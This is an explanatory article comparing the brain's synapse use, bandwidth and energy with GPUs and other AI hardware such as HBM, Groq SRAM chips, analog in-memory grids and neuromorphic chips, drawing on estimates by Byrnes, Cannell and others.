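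The brain doesn't use its synapses in order, either. Even if all neurons fired at random at the same average rate, 37% of synapses would receive no signal during those 1 to 10 seconds. Since some neurons fire much more than others, the real share must be higher.

People can recognise about ten images a second. In the tenth of a second that one image takes, the brain can use at most 1% to 10% of its synapses, whereas a dense language model uses every weight for every token. In this respect the brain is closer to a mixture-of-experts model.

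Byrnes concludes from everyday experience that most of what a person knows stays inactive until some other thought leads to it. For example, someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, and then see the likeness at once. If the brain compared each new sight with everything it had stored, the hint would be unnecessary. A computer that recalled things as the brain does would need to read only a small part of its memory at a time, but it would also need a way to find the right part.

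### Why the ratio comes out at one

The brain has about 600 times as many bytes per operation as the H100 in the table, but only because each synaptic event counts as both a read and an operation. An H100 also reads at least a byte per operation if we count reads from registers, which sit beside the arithmetic circuits and supply the inputs to each operation. But the brain has far more memory that close to its computation. An H100's registers hold at most about a kilobyte per thread, and everything else has to come from further away. In the brain, all 100 trillion synapses are where the computation happens.

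A less circular ratio would use an estimate of the brain's computation that doesn't come from counting synaptic events. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is only partly independent, because he relied heavily on the same count, but it allows for everything the simplest model leaves out. Dividing 10 to 100 terabytes a second by his estimate gives 0.01 to 0.1 bytes per operation, or 6 to 60 times the H100's figure. The true ratio could be higher, since Carlsmith chose a number he thought was enough and the brain may do less. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would have far fewer bytes per operation than any GPU.

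AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimated the brain's computation from its communication. It treated each synaptic event as one step between two points in a network, which supercomputer tests also measure, and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 floating-point operations (FLOP) for every step they could make, so AI Impacts multiplied by that ratio and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The method assumes that the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as supercomputers, so it can't show whether the brain's ratio is better.

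### Sending impulses across the brain

Impulses travel slowly between neurons. Axons with a fatty insulating layer carry them at up to about 100 metres a second, and thin axons without it carry them at around 1 metre a second. At 10 metres a second, an impulse takes 15 milliseconds to cover 15 centimetres. GPUs can combine their results in about 7 microseconds, roughly 2,000 times as fast. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum is largely a workaround for the delay in the brain's signals.

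The amount of data is small as well. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a rough estimate in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of the impulse matters to the nearest millisecond, each impulse picks out one of 1,000 moments, which conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Timing to the nearest microsecond would only double this.

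About 100 million axons cross the corpus callosum, the thick bundle that joins the two halves of the brain. That is one axon for every 200 neurons in the cortex. If each carries 10 bits a second, together they carry 125 megabytes a second. Christiano estimated that all long-distance traffic in the brain totals about a gigabyte a second, while Micron's newest solid-state drive can read 28 gigabytes a second. He estimated 100 gigabytes a second for traffic over short distances, within which each neuron can reach about 10 million others.

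He compared these figures with NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017. Its memory has about ten times the brain's short-distance bandwidth, and its links to other chips have 300 times the brain's long-distance bandwidth. For Rubin, the ratios are about 190 and 3,000, now that NVIDIA has lowered the speed of its links from 3.6 to 3 terabytes a second. Christiano suggested that someone who knew nothing else about the brain should also expect it to compute no faster than the V100, which performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith replied that the brain exceeds the V100 on other measures, since storing its synapses would take at least 3,000 V100s, each using 300 watts.

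Christiano's 100 gigabytes a second counts the messages neurons send, while the table's 10 to 100 terabytes a second counts the stored synapse strengths those messages use. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second and send 10 bits, they send about 110 gigabytes of messages a second. Each message reaches more than a thousand synapses on average and uses the strength stored in each one. A GPU's memory bandwidth has to carry both the strengths and the messages, so comparing it with the brain's messages alone makes the brain look slower than it is.

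Even so, the brain uses more energy sending messages than computing. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated where the cortex's energy goes in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to other parts of the brain, to keeping cells alive and to losses in turning glucose into usable energy. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation, and 0.1 watts reflects a narrow definition.

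Computers also use more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a 64,000-fold difference between the energy needed to fetch two 32-bit numbers from memory and the energy needed to add them. The gap is much smaller on an AI accelerator. When Rubin multiplies a matrix by a single vector, reading the weights takes at least 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic. By these rough measures, the gap is smaller in the brain than in a GPU working on one input at a time, but the brain still uses far more energy to send signals than to compute with them.

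Long connections also take up a lot of room. White matter, which consists mostly of long insulated axons, makes up about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*, a review of how brains save energy. White matter uses less energy than grey matter, where the synapses are. The brain limits its wiring by connecting neurons densely to their neighbours and sparsely to distant regions. Two neurons far apart in the cortex are very unlikely to share a synapse, but a signal can usually get from one to the other through only a few other cells. Each of those cells has to receive enough impulses to fire, which typically adds a delay of several milliseconds.

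## What would it take to run a brain-sized network on AI chips?

A network with as many synapses as the brain would fill the memory of about 350 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, or five racks, at one byte per synapse. Six of those GPUs could read the synapses as fast as the brain uses them, and one could do the arithmetic if it could skip the idle synapses. Researchers disagree about whether an AI as capable as a person needs a network that large. Estimates of the hardware such an AI would need range from one gaming computer to a machine that uses megawatts of power.

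### One gaming card or a hundred

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means able to do original science at John von Neumann's level. He assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have had about three years to make it efficient, and he excludes training. Nobody has shown a system like this running on a gaming card, so these estimates are untested.

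The graphics card Byrnes has in mind is NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, reads about 1 terabyte a second and does 83 trillion operations a second. He assumes the brain has at most 100 trillion synaptic events a second and counts one operation for each, which roughly matches the card's speed. For memory, he counts only what a person has learned, which he estimated in 2023 at about 10 gigabytes. The card could read all of that 100 times a second.

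He kept his odds in 2024 even after raising that figure to 100 gigabytes, because he had left room for error in his other guesses. That seems too relaxed, since the card can't hold 100 gigabytes and fetching the rest from the computer's ordinary memory would be far slower. His claim now holds only if the true figure is in the lower part of his range.

A critic in the comments, apparently Jacob Cannell, accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ events a second but disputes that a graphics card can process them. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full matrices. Most neurons in a patch of cortex have no synapse with most of the others, so at least nine in ten entries in a matrix of their connections would be zeros. Counting the zeros, the network has 10¹⁵ entries. Processing them all 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1,200 times what an RTX 4090 can do.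 Byrnes replies by pointing to his earlier discussion of Cannell's objections.

The critic also objects that memory bandwidth limits speed, because a card running one brain can't reuse the weights it reads across a batch of inputs. If each synaptic event requires reading one byte, the network must read 10¹⁴ bytes a second. A card reads 10¹², so the network needs 100 cards.

But 100 cards have only 2.4 terabytes of memory in total, and the synapses take up 100 terabytes. The table shows how many chips one copy of the network needs to meet each requirement separately.

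| Requirement | RTX 4090 | H100 | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 100 TB of synapses | 4,200 | 1,250 | 350 |
| Read 100 TB a second | 100 | 30 | 6 |
| Do 10¹⁴ operations a second, skipping idle synapses | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Do 10¹⁷ operations a second, zeros included | 100–1,200 | 50 | 6 |

The RTX 4090's range in the last row depends on how many bits each number uses. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the highest value measured, the figures in the top row fall by about 40%, but memory capacity still determines the size of the machine.

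Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI accelerators, made different assumptions (68 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, all updated 1,000 times a second) but reached a similar result. The arithmetic would need only 17 H100s, but the weights would need 68 terabytes of memory, so the engineer allowed for 960 GPUs and guessed a total cost of $50 million. The estimate greatly overstates the arithmetic, since its update rate is at least a thousand times the brain's average firing rate, yet memory capacity still determines the number of chips.

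### Does a fast circuit have to be large?

None of this is a problem for Byrnes's argument if an AI needs fewer than 100 trillion weights. For the AI to fit in an RTX 4090's memory, each byte would have to replace about 4,200 synapses.

The critic agrees that the brain probably stores much less than 100 terabytes of information, but argues that this has nothing to do with the size of its circuit, because a circuit that runs efficiently is never a compressed one. His example is the neural radiance field, a network that stores a three-dimensional scene in little memory. The computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A tree or table of the scene's contents takes up far more memory, but the computer reads only a few entries for each point. He thinks the brain's language areas and a language model compute much the same thing, but the brain uses a large circuit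 sparsely while the model uses all of a small one.

A commenter on Cannell's article *Brain Efficiency* gave a simpler example of the same trade-off. A programmer who has to produce the sine of any number in two clock cycles needs a giant table of precomputed answers. With ten cycles, a much smaller table is enough, and with 200, the computer can calculate the answer without a table.

This example also supports Byrnes's argument. The brain can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. Its neurons take around 10 milliseconds per step, so it has time for only about ten steps in a row. It may need the equivalent of very large tables because it is slow. A chip runs about a billion clock cycles a second, so it can take many more steps in the same time and store less.

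A faster computation doesn't always need more memory. A sorted list of a million names takes up no more room than an unsorted one, and a computer can find any name in it in about 20 steps. Still, there is often a trade-off between memory and computing time. One of Byrnes's critics argued that spare capacity helps networks learn, and cited a theory of infinitely large networks. Byrnes replied that people do calculations for those networks without infinite memory, so a compact version of an oversized network should exist. The critic agreed that it does, but said the time to train it grows with the square of the number of examples.

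Byrnes tried to test the argument with numbers. If the brain uses extra synapses to save arithmetic, it should get more thinking out of each operation than a compact model does. He counted 3 × 10¹¹ operations for running GPT-3 once forwards, to predict a token, and once backwards, to work out how its weights should change. He compared this with 0.3 seconds of activity in the tenth of the cortex that deals with language, which he estimated at 3 × 10¹² operations. By these estimates, GPT-3 gets ten times as much out of each operation as the brain does.

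The critic put GPT-3's total closer to 8 × 10¹¹ operations. His estimate is more accurate, because the forward run alone takes two operations for each of 175 billion weights. He also pointed out that the brain's figure could be ten times lower, which would make the two about equal, within the uncertainty. The comparison also relies on a guess that one run of GPT-3 is equivalent to 0.3 seconds of thought, so it is weak evidence for either side.

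Byrnes's better reply is that a computer need not copy synapses one for one. In one model of how neurons work, a branch of a neuron responds only when about ten neighbouring synapses receive impulses at once, so the ten act as a single connection. He suspects that groups of cells duplicate one another's connections in a similar way, which could raise the ratio to 100 synapses per connection. If the brain represents an idea by a random set of active neurons, a program could give the set a serial number instead of simulating every cell in it.

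Grouping connections by 100 leaves a trillion of them, and storing those at one byte each takes the memory of 42 RTX 4090s. To fit them on one card, Byrnes needs to cut memory by another factor of about 40, and he has no detailed account of how to do that.

He offers an analogy instead. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly or, much more slowly, simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. An ordinary 25-megahertz computer of the 1990s could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a nearly perfect imitation needed a 3-gigahertz machine. Programmers could leave out details of the console because they knew what the games were supposed to do, but nobody knows the brain's methods well enough to say which details a program can leave out.

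Others think that even counting every synapse once gives too low an estimate. A researcher known as Davidad estimates 1,000 operations per second for each synapse, mostly for learning. He supposes that the chemistry around each synapse behaves like a system of about ten changing quantities, updated 100 times a second. If a computer had to store all ten at one byte each and read them at that rate, the network would need about 50 Vera Rubin racks for storage and 70 for reading. Davidad gave the 1,000-operation estimate in a short post on X and offered no measurement of how many of the ten quantities matter.

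### A thousand copies on a thousand GPUs

Cannell's own proposal relies on a mismatch shown in the table above: chips with enough memory for a brain-sized network have far more bandwidth and arithmetic than one copy of it needs. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that one 2021 GPU could do the brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Running the network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, which could run about 1,000 copies at once. He wrote that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train such a population in about a month for about $1 million.

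The copies would all share one set of weights, so the GPUs could batch them as a server batches requests from its users. Cannell accepts that the copies would all be the same mind, although they could have different experiences, and that they would run only at about human speed. Adding a million GPUs would allow more copies without making any of them faster. Together, 1,000 copies would get through about 80 years of experience in a month.

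The number 1,000 is rounded to a power of ten. At 24 gigabytes each, it would take about 4,200 of the gaming GPUs he cites to hold 100 terabytes. Each copy also has to store its own neurons' current state, much like a KV cache. At one byte per neuron, that is 86 gigabytes per copy, or 86 terabytes for all 1,000 copies, nearly as much memory as their shared synapses take up.

Sharing each memory read among 1,000 copies of the network also helps less if the neurons fire as rarely as the brain's do. Suppose each neuron fires once a second and the computer updates the network 100 times a second. In each update, a synapse receives an impulse in only one copy in a hundred, so each read is useful to about ten copies instead of 1,000. GPUs built for full matrices would still do the arithmetic for all 1,000, and 99% of the multiplications would be by zero.

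Cannell's estimate is hard to reconcile with the objection to Byrnes. If one copy needs 10¹⁷ operations a second because the hardware can't skip zeros, then 1,000 GPUs that each do 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second can run one to ten copies. To run 1,000 copies, the software has to skip most of the idle synapses, and then the copies share few memory reads.

The same calculation for 2026 hardware gives a limit of about 60 to 700 copies of the network. Five Vera Rubin racks, with 360 GPUs in total, can hold the synapses. Together they read 7,000 terabytes a second and do about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If they multiply full matrices, zeros included, arithmetic limits them to about 60 copies. If they read only the synapses that receive impulses, bandwidth limits them to about 70 copies at 10¹⁴ events a second per copy, or 700 at 10¹³. These numbers assume that the chips run at full speed,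 which they wouldn't.

### Checking the kilowatt

In the discussion of his article, Cannell estimated that the whole system would use about a megawatt, or a kilowatt per copy, which is about 50 times a brain's power use. Fetching weights uses most of the energy in a memory-limited system, so the kilowatt estimate can be checked using HBM's energy use of 40 to 80 picojoules per byte.

| How the GPUs read the synapses | Data read for each copy | Power for reading alone |
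|---|---|---|
| All of them, 100 times a second, for one copy | 10,000 TB/s | 400–800 kW |
| All of them, 100 times a second, shared by 1,000 copies | 10 TB/s | 0.4–0.8 kW |
| Only those that receive impulses, without sharing | 10–100 TB/s | 0.4–8 kW |

Without sharing, the first method takes hundreds of kilowatts. Cannell's article gives a similar figure of 300 kilowatts for a GPU system that reads every synapse of one brain 100 times a second. Sharing among 1,000 copies brings the power per copy within his figure of one kilowatt. But a GPU can't read its full memory 100 times a second. An H100 can do so about 40 times a second and a Rubin GPU nearly 70, which may be enough, since the effect of an impulse lasts around 20 milliseconds.

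The last row needs no sharing and reaches a kilowatt if the number of events is near the low end of the range. Cannell also made this argument in a later comment. He assumed 10¹⁴ events a second and 10 picojoules per byte, which is low for current memory. That gives 1 kilowatt before counting any arithmetic, or 4 kilowatts at 40 picojoules per byte.

A kilowatt per copy is possible, but a higher figure is more likely on present chips. Five Vera Rubin racks use about 900 kilowatts at full power, or 13 to 15 kilowatts for each of 60 to 70 copies. Byrnes doubts that this matters. He calculated that a chip using 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much power as the brain, would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than his local minimum wage. The hardware costs much more than the power, so the cost of a copy depends more on how many GPUs it needs than on how much power it uses.

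### What the prize reviewers found

Cannell's article made the larger claim that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency for a computer of its size. If so, chips could never become much more efficient than the brain without a radically different technology. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong user who was impressed by the article but couldn't judge its physics offered money to anyone who would examine it closely.

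More than 100 comments followed. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners: Byrnes, two commenters called DaemonicSigil and spxtr, and Ege Erdil, who later wrote the paper on the economics of running language models. Each got $150, and Cannell contributed part of the money. The organiser chose them for making new and substantial technical arguments, but called this a layman's judgement.

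Criticism focused on Cannell's estimate of the minimum energy needed to send a bit along a wire. He modelled the wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each copying the bit from the one before. Each copy overwrites the tile's old value, so Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for it. Adding up the tiles gives about 100 femtojoules (a tenth of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, or 10 femtojoules with elaborate error correction. Real chips use about the same amount, which Cannell took as confirmation of his estimate.

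Byrnes objected that a short wire does not copy anything. If the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimetre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. Its parts never hold different bits, so there is nothing to erase.

Erdil suggested looking for a real cable that would break the limit, and one of the comments worked out an example. A 100-metre coaxial cable, fed with 1 watt at 5 gigahertz, delivers 94 milliwatts at the far end and turns the rest into heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, it could carry up to 160 gigabits a second. It would then use about 0.05 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. This was calculated from the cable's specifications, and no one sent data at that rate. But a physical minimum has to hold for every wire, so the calculation is enough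 to refute it.

The organiser had given a talk on Cannell's ideas and ended up "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was likely invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about hardware trade-offs sensible. Separately, a commenter under the award post objected that Cannell's method estimates the resources needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms, not how much computation the brain does, so it can't easily show that the brain is efficient.

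None of this changes the kilowatt estimate much, because the energy per byte in the table above comes from real memory, not from a theory of wires. The cable in the example is over two centimetres thick, and the commenter who did the calculation agreed that wires in actual processors use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, for engineering reasons. The review did weaken the argument that chips can't improve much on these figures.

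### Copying the brain impulse by impulse

Neuroscientists have run networks of billions of simulated neurons on supercomputers, generally much more slowly than real time. These simulations reproduce individual impulses, which an AI may not need to do. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives a mathematical argument that current chips can't practically simulate a whole human brain in this way because of barriers in communication, memory bandwidth and energy.

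Running a brain-sized network would require a memory bandwidth of 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second, about 1,400 times what an H100 can read. This assumes 86 billion neurons, one impulse per neuron per second, 7,000 synapses per neuron and 8 bytes per synaptic event. At a tenth of the firing rate, the network would still need 140 times the H100's bandwidth, and the preprint estimates that memory would need 20 to 30 years to catch up.

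Two of the four numbers are too high. Multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron gives 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, although the preprint elsewhere puts the brain's total at about 10¹⁴. The preprint also allows 8 bytes per event, to read a 32-bit weight and write back a 32-bit total, but weights can be a byte or less, and a chip can keep running totals in its on-chip memory. With 10¹⁴ synapses and one byte per event, the required memory bandwidth falls to 100 terabytes a second, nearly 50 times lower.

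The estimate of 20 to 30 years also assumes that one GPU does all the work. Synapses are easy to divide among many GPUs, because each GPU can hold and read its own share. Four Vera Rubin racks could supply even the full 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second.

The preprint makes a better point about the order in which chips read memory. GPUs reach full bandwidth when they read long runs of neighbouring data. The synapses that one impulse reaches may be scattered across memory, and by the preprint's figures scattered access achieves only 1% to 10% of peak speed. If so, reading 100 terabytes a second would take as much bandwidth as one to seven racks supply at their peak. The network needs five racks for memory capacity anyway, so one copy could still run at roughly human speed, but little bandwidth would be left for other copies. Programmers might avoid part of this loss by storing each sending neuron's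 synapses together.

The preprint's calculation of the communication barrier contains two mistakes. The argument is that a flat chip has less room for connections than a three-dimensional brain, and that this multiplies the traffic by the sixth root of the number of neurons. The preprint gives this root as 660, but the sixth root of 86 billion is about 66. It also calculates a total for the whole network and then applies that total to each neuron, which multiplies the total by about ten billion.

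The preprint's estimate of the energy barrier assumes 60 picojoules per operation, which it gets by dividing the H100's 700 watts by 10¹³ operations a second. But the H100 does 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the energy is at most 0.35 picojoules per operation, about 170 times less. At that rate, the arithmetic for 10¹⁴ events a second would take 35 watts instead of 6 kilowatts. The preprint multiplies its 6 kilowatts by ten to allow for memory, which makes 60 kilowatts. Its range for the whole system runs up to 6 megawatts, and the abstract gives only this highest figure.

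Reading 10¹⁴ bytes a second from HBM takes 4 to 8 kilowatts, so even the low end of the preprint's power range is about ten times too high for the reads alone. A single copy of the network would still occupy five racks, which can draw about 900 kilowatts. It would use well under 2% of their peak bandwidth, though scattered reads would use more. The preprint describes its barriers as minimum requirements that a large enough cluster could get past. It puts that cluster at 10,000 to a million GPUs, but the figures here give about 350.

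## Can chips keep memory and computation in the same place?

Some chips now in production keep a model's weights beside their arithmetic circuits, but they have very little memory. NVIDIA's Groq 3 chip can read its whole memory in about 3 microseconds, while the company's Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read its own. But a Groq 3 chip holds only half a gigabyte, so a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights would need about 3,200 of them. Memory cells that do the multiplying themselves might be both dense and fast, but so far they are noisy and hard to rewrite, and most are still in laboratories.

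### Stacking memory closer to the processor

The most modest approach keeps memory and processor separate but shortens the distance between them. HBM already does this, connecting to the GPU through an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. According to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026), a stack of the previous generation, HBM3E, holds up to 36 gigabytes and delivers up to 1.28 terabytes a second. Micron's 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack delivers over 2.8 terabytes a second, although the stacks in Rubin run at 2.4.

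The HBM4 standard allows up to 16 layers and 64 gigabytes per stack, and later generations may reach 24 layers. But all the layers share the connections at the bottom, so a taller stack holds more data without delivering it any faster. Micron's 16-layer samples hold a third more data than its 12-layer stack, so at the same speed they would take a third longer to read.

Rubin would need about 450 times its current bandwidth to multiply a matrix by a single vector at full speed. If bandwidth kept growing 2.4-fold every two years, closing the gap would take 14 years, even if arithmetic stopped getting faster.

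Putting the memory on top of the processor would help more, but the heat is hard to manage. Imec (2025), a Belgian chip research centre, found that a GPU with HBM mounted directly on it would reach 140.7°C while training AI models. DRAM cells lose their charge faster as they warm up, and ordinary DRAM already has to refresh its cells twice as often above 85°C. Imec got the peak down to 70.8°C by removing the bottom layer of each memory stack, merging memory chips, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU.

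TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators* reports that the last of these measures, halving the GPU's clock rate, slowed training by only 28%. If halving the clock doubles the time that arithmetic takes, arithmetic accounted for only 30% to 40% of the original time, and the rest was presumably spent moving data. Imec therefore expects more computing from each square millimetre of package, even though each GPU runs more slowly. These results come from simulations, and a real stack would also have to survive years of heating and cooling.

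### Keeping every weight in SRAM

Other designers leave out HBM. They divide a model's weights among the SRAM of many chips. The weights stay there, and only the vectors move between chips. Groq's chips work this way, and in December 2025 NVIDIA licensed the company's technology and hired most of its engineers in a $20 billion deal. The Groq 3 is the first product of that deal. The table compares it with Rubin, using NVIDIA's published figures.

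| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM4 | 0.5 GB of SRAM |
| Bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| 8-bit petaFLOP/s | 17.5 | 1.2 |
| Bytes per operation | 0.0011 | 0.125 |
| Share of arithmetic in use with one vector | 0.2% | 25% |
| Time to read all of memory once | 15 ms | 0.003 ms |
| Chips needed to hold 1.6 trillion one-byte weights | 6 | 3,200 |
| Chips needed to hold 100 TB of synapses | 350 | 200,000 |

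The Groq chip has over 100 times as much memory bandwidth per operation as Rubin. This is still less than the half a byte per operation that a single vector requires, but a batch of four users is enough to use the chip's full computing capacity.

The best independent measurement comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA Groq 3 system generated 3,431 tokens a second for one user with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, on a task with 100,000 tokens of context. The fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favors NVIDIA because Artificial Analysis tested a private service that handled one request at a time, while the public services were also serving other customers. NVIDIA also presented a figure of 10,996 tokens a second with the same model, which its speaker described as self-reported.

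Even 3,431 tokens a second is faster than a single Rubin GPU can manage when it writes one token at a time, because it can read the 31 gigabytes of weights only about 620 times a second. On the Groq system, the weights fill 62 chips. If each chip held its own slice of the layers and the chips worked one after another, reading the weights would take about 0.2 milliseconds per token, and passing the vector between chips would take another 0.02 milliseconds. The system would then write roughly 4,400 tokens a second, not far above the measured speed. To go much faster, the chips have to work on the same layer at once or check drafted tokens in groups.

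A full Groq rack has 256 chips and 128 gigabytes of memory. It can hold four copies of Gemma, but a model with 1.6 trillion weights would take up 13 racks, while one Vera Rubin rack could hold a dozen copies of that larger model. Conversations take up memory too. For a text as long as a novel, Mistral Large 2 needs a KV cache of 36 gigabytes, which would fill 72 Groq chips.

NVIDIA therefore sells the two kinds of rack as a pair. Rubin GPUs read the prompt, store the KV cache and do the attention step for each new token, while Groq chips run the feedforward blocks. This division suits mixture-of-experts models, in which users share few of the weights that the chips read, because reading a weight from SRAM for just one user takes little time.

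NVIDIA measured three to five times as much output from the pair as from Rubin alone, on a model with 2 trillion weights and 400,000 tokens of cached text. It also advertises up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt, but that is relative to its previous generation of racks, with each user receiving 400 tokens a second. GPUs do especially badly at such speeds because they have to keep their batches small.

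Cerebras, an American company, avoids some of the traffic between chips by making one enormous chip from a whole wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers usually cut into dozens of chips. Its new system, the CS4, has a memory bandwidth of 43 petabytes a second, which the company says is 2,000 times that of a single Rubin GPU. The CS4 is a large machine, however, and its bandwidth is about 30 times that of a full Vera Rubin rack. That matches the company's claim that the CS4 runs up to 30 times as fast as GPUs, though nobody outside Cerebras appears to have tested the speed claim yet.

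A wafer doesn't solve the capacity problem either. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), an Argonne National Laboratory review of brain-inspired hardware, puts the memory limit of even an expensive wafer-scale system at about a hundred gigabytes. At that size, 1.6 trillion one-byte weights would need at least 16 wafers. A smaller system can keep the weights in external memory and load them as needed, but then the bottleneck returns.

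### Multiplying with resistors

In analog in-memory computing, the memory cells do the arithmetic. The weights are stored in a grid of wires with a resistive cell at each crossing. Each cell's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it, is proportional to one weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the horizontal wires.

Two laws of circuits do the rest. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it, so each cell multiplies. By Kirchhoff's current law, all the current that flows into a wire has to flow out of it, so each vertical wire adds up the currents from its cells. The current at the bottom of a wire with N cells is

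I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + G_N V_N,

which is an inner product. With conductances of 1, 2 and 3 microsiemens and voltages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the current is 0.4 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 3.2 microamps. A grid with N wires in each direction does N² multiplications at once, and no weight moves. Conductance can't be negative, so designers use two cells for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

Several kinds of memory cell can both store a value and compute with it. In resistive memory (ReRAM), a strong electrical pulse changes the resistance of a thin film. Flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, traps electric charge instead. Manufacturers stack flash cells in layers and keep adding more, so flash density is still growing, while density growth in SRAM and DRAM has slowed.

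An analog grid's answers are only approximate, because currents fluctuate, conductances drift, and no cell matches its weight exactly. If each of N products is off by a random 5%, the errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of N. But a neural network's products are positive and negative and largely cancel too, so their sum also grows with the square root of N, and the result stays about 5% wrong however large the grid is. Neural networks tolerate some error, and developers often round weights to 4 bits. But a digital chip makes the same rounding error every time, while an analog grid's error varies between runs and between chips.

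The larger problem is the energy used to convert between analog and digital signals. The steps between matrix multiplications usually run on digital circuits, so the chip has to turn numbers into voltages and measured currents back into numbers. Suppose a grid has 64 rows, each cell stores 2 bits, and the chip feeds in its 8-bit inputs one bit at a time. Each current then represents a whole number from 0 to 192, which an 8-bit converter can report exactly. An 8-bit weight takes up four cells and an input takes eight steps, so the chip makes 32 conversions for every 64 multiplications. At a plausible 1 picojoule per 8-bit conversion, the conversions use half a picojoule for each multiplication and its addition, while Rubin uses at most 0.26.

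Making the grid larger doesn't help much. Doubling the number of rows lets twice as many share each conversion, but it also doubles the number of possible totals, so the converter needs a ninth bit. Each extra bit at least roughly doubles the energy of a conversion. Designers can save energy by using coarser converters and accepting more error.

In this example the grid uses more energy than the digital chip for arithmetic but saves energy on memory. Reading a one-byte weight from HBM takes at least 40 picojoules, 80 times as much as the grid uses to multiply by it. With a large batch that energy hardly matters, but with one user the grid would be far more efficient. Olin-Ammentorp similarly concludes that digital chips have reduced the expected gains in arithmetic by using shorter numbers, and that analog grids can succeed only if they avoid most of the conversions between analog and digital.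 They might do so by staying analog from one layer to the next, or by representing a number as the timing of a pulse instead of its height, which takes less energy to convert.

Writing to the grid is slow because the chip sets each cell by applying a pulse, measuring the result and repeating until the value is close enough. Flash cells also wear out after a limited number of writes. These limits make learning on the chip difficult, but they matter little for a finished model whose weights never change. A language model would still need ordinary circuits for attention, because attention multiplies queries by keys and the computer produces both while it reads and writes text.

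Some grids can use the same cells to multiply in the reverse direction, from outputs to inputs, which could help with learning. The chip applies voltages to the vertical wires and measures currents on the horizontal ones. Training requires this calculation, and a digital chip has to read all the weights again to do it.

Researchers have separately built ReRAM cells that store several distinct levels, cells that survive many writes, cells that keep their values for a long time, and large grids of cells. According to Olin-Ammentorp, combining all of these in one commercial-scale system remains difficult. Olin-Ammentorp also argues in the review that demonstrations on MNIST, a 30-year-old collection of handwritten digits, can't show that a technique would work for modern AI.

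Digital in-memory computing avoids the noise and signal conversions of analog designs by putting simple arithmetic circuits beside the memory banks of a DRAM or flash chip. Data still move, but only a short distance. The circuits have to be small, so they can do fewer kinds of operations than a GPU.

### Chips that compute with spikes

Neuromorphic chips copy more of the brain's design. Their artificial neurons send each other impulses called spikes, and each neuron's current state is stored beside the weights of its synapses. The chip does no work for a synapse until a spike arrives, so it saves the energy a GPU would use to multiply the weights of idle synapses by zero.

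IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip, a model for later designs, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and ran on about 65 milliwatts, according to Patel and Singh. About 390,000 of these chips would have as many synapses as a brain. They would draw about 25 kilowatts, over a thousand times what the brain uses, not counting the power used by the links between them.

Most newer results come from small devices. BrainChip's Akida learns on the chip and uses only milliwatts of power, which suits wearable devices. Speck, a chip that combines a camera sensor with a spiking processor, uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts for typical vision tasks. IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside computation but doesn't use spikes. It is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on image recognition.

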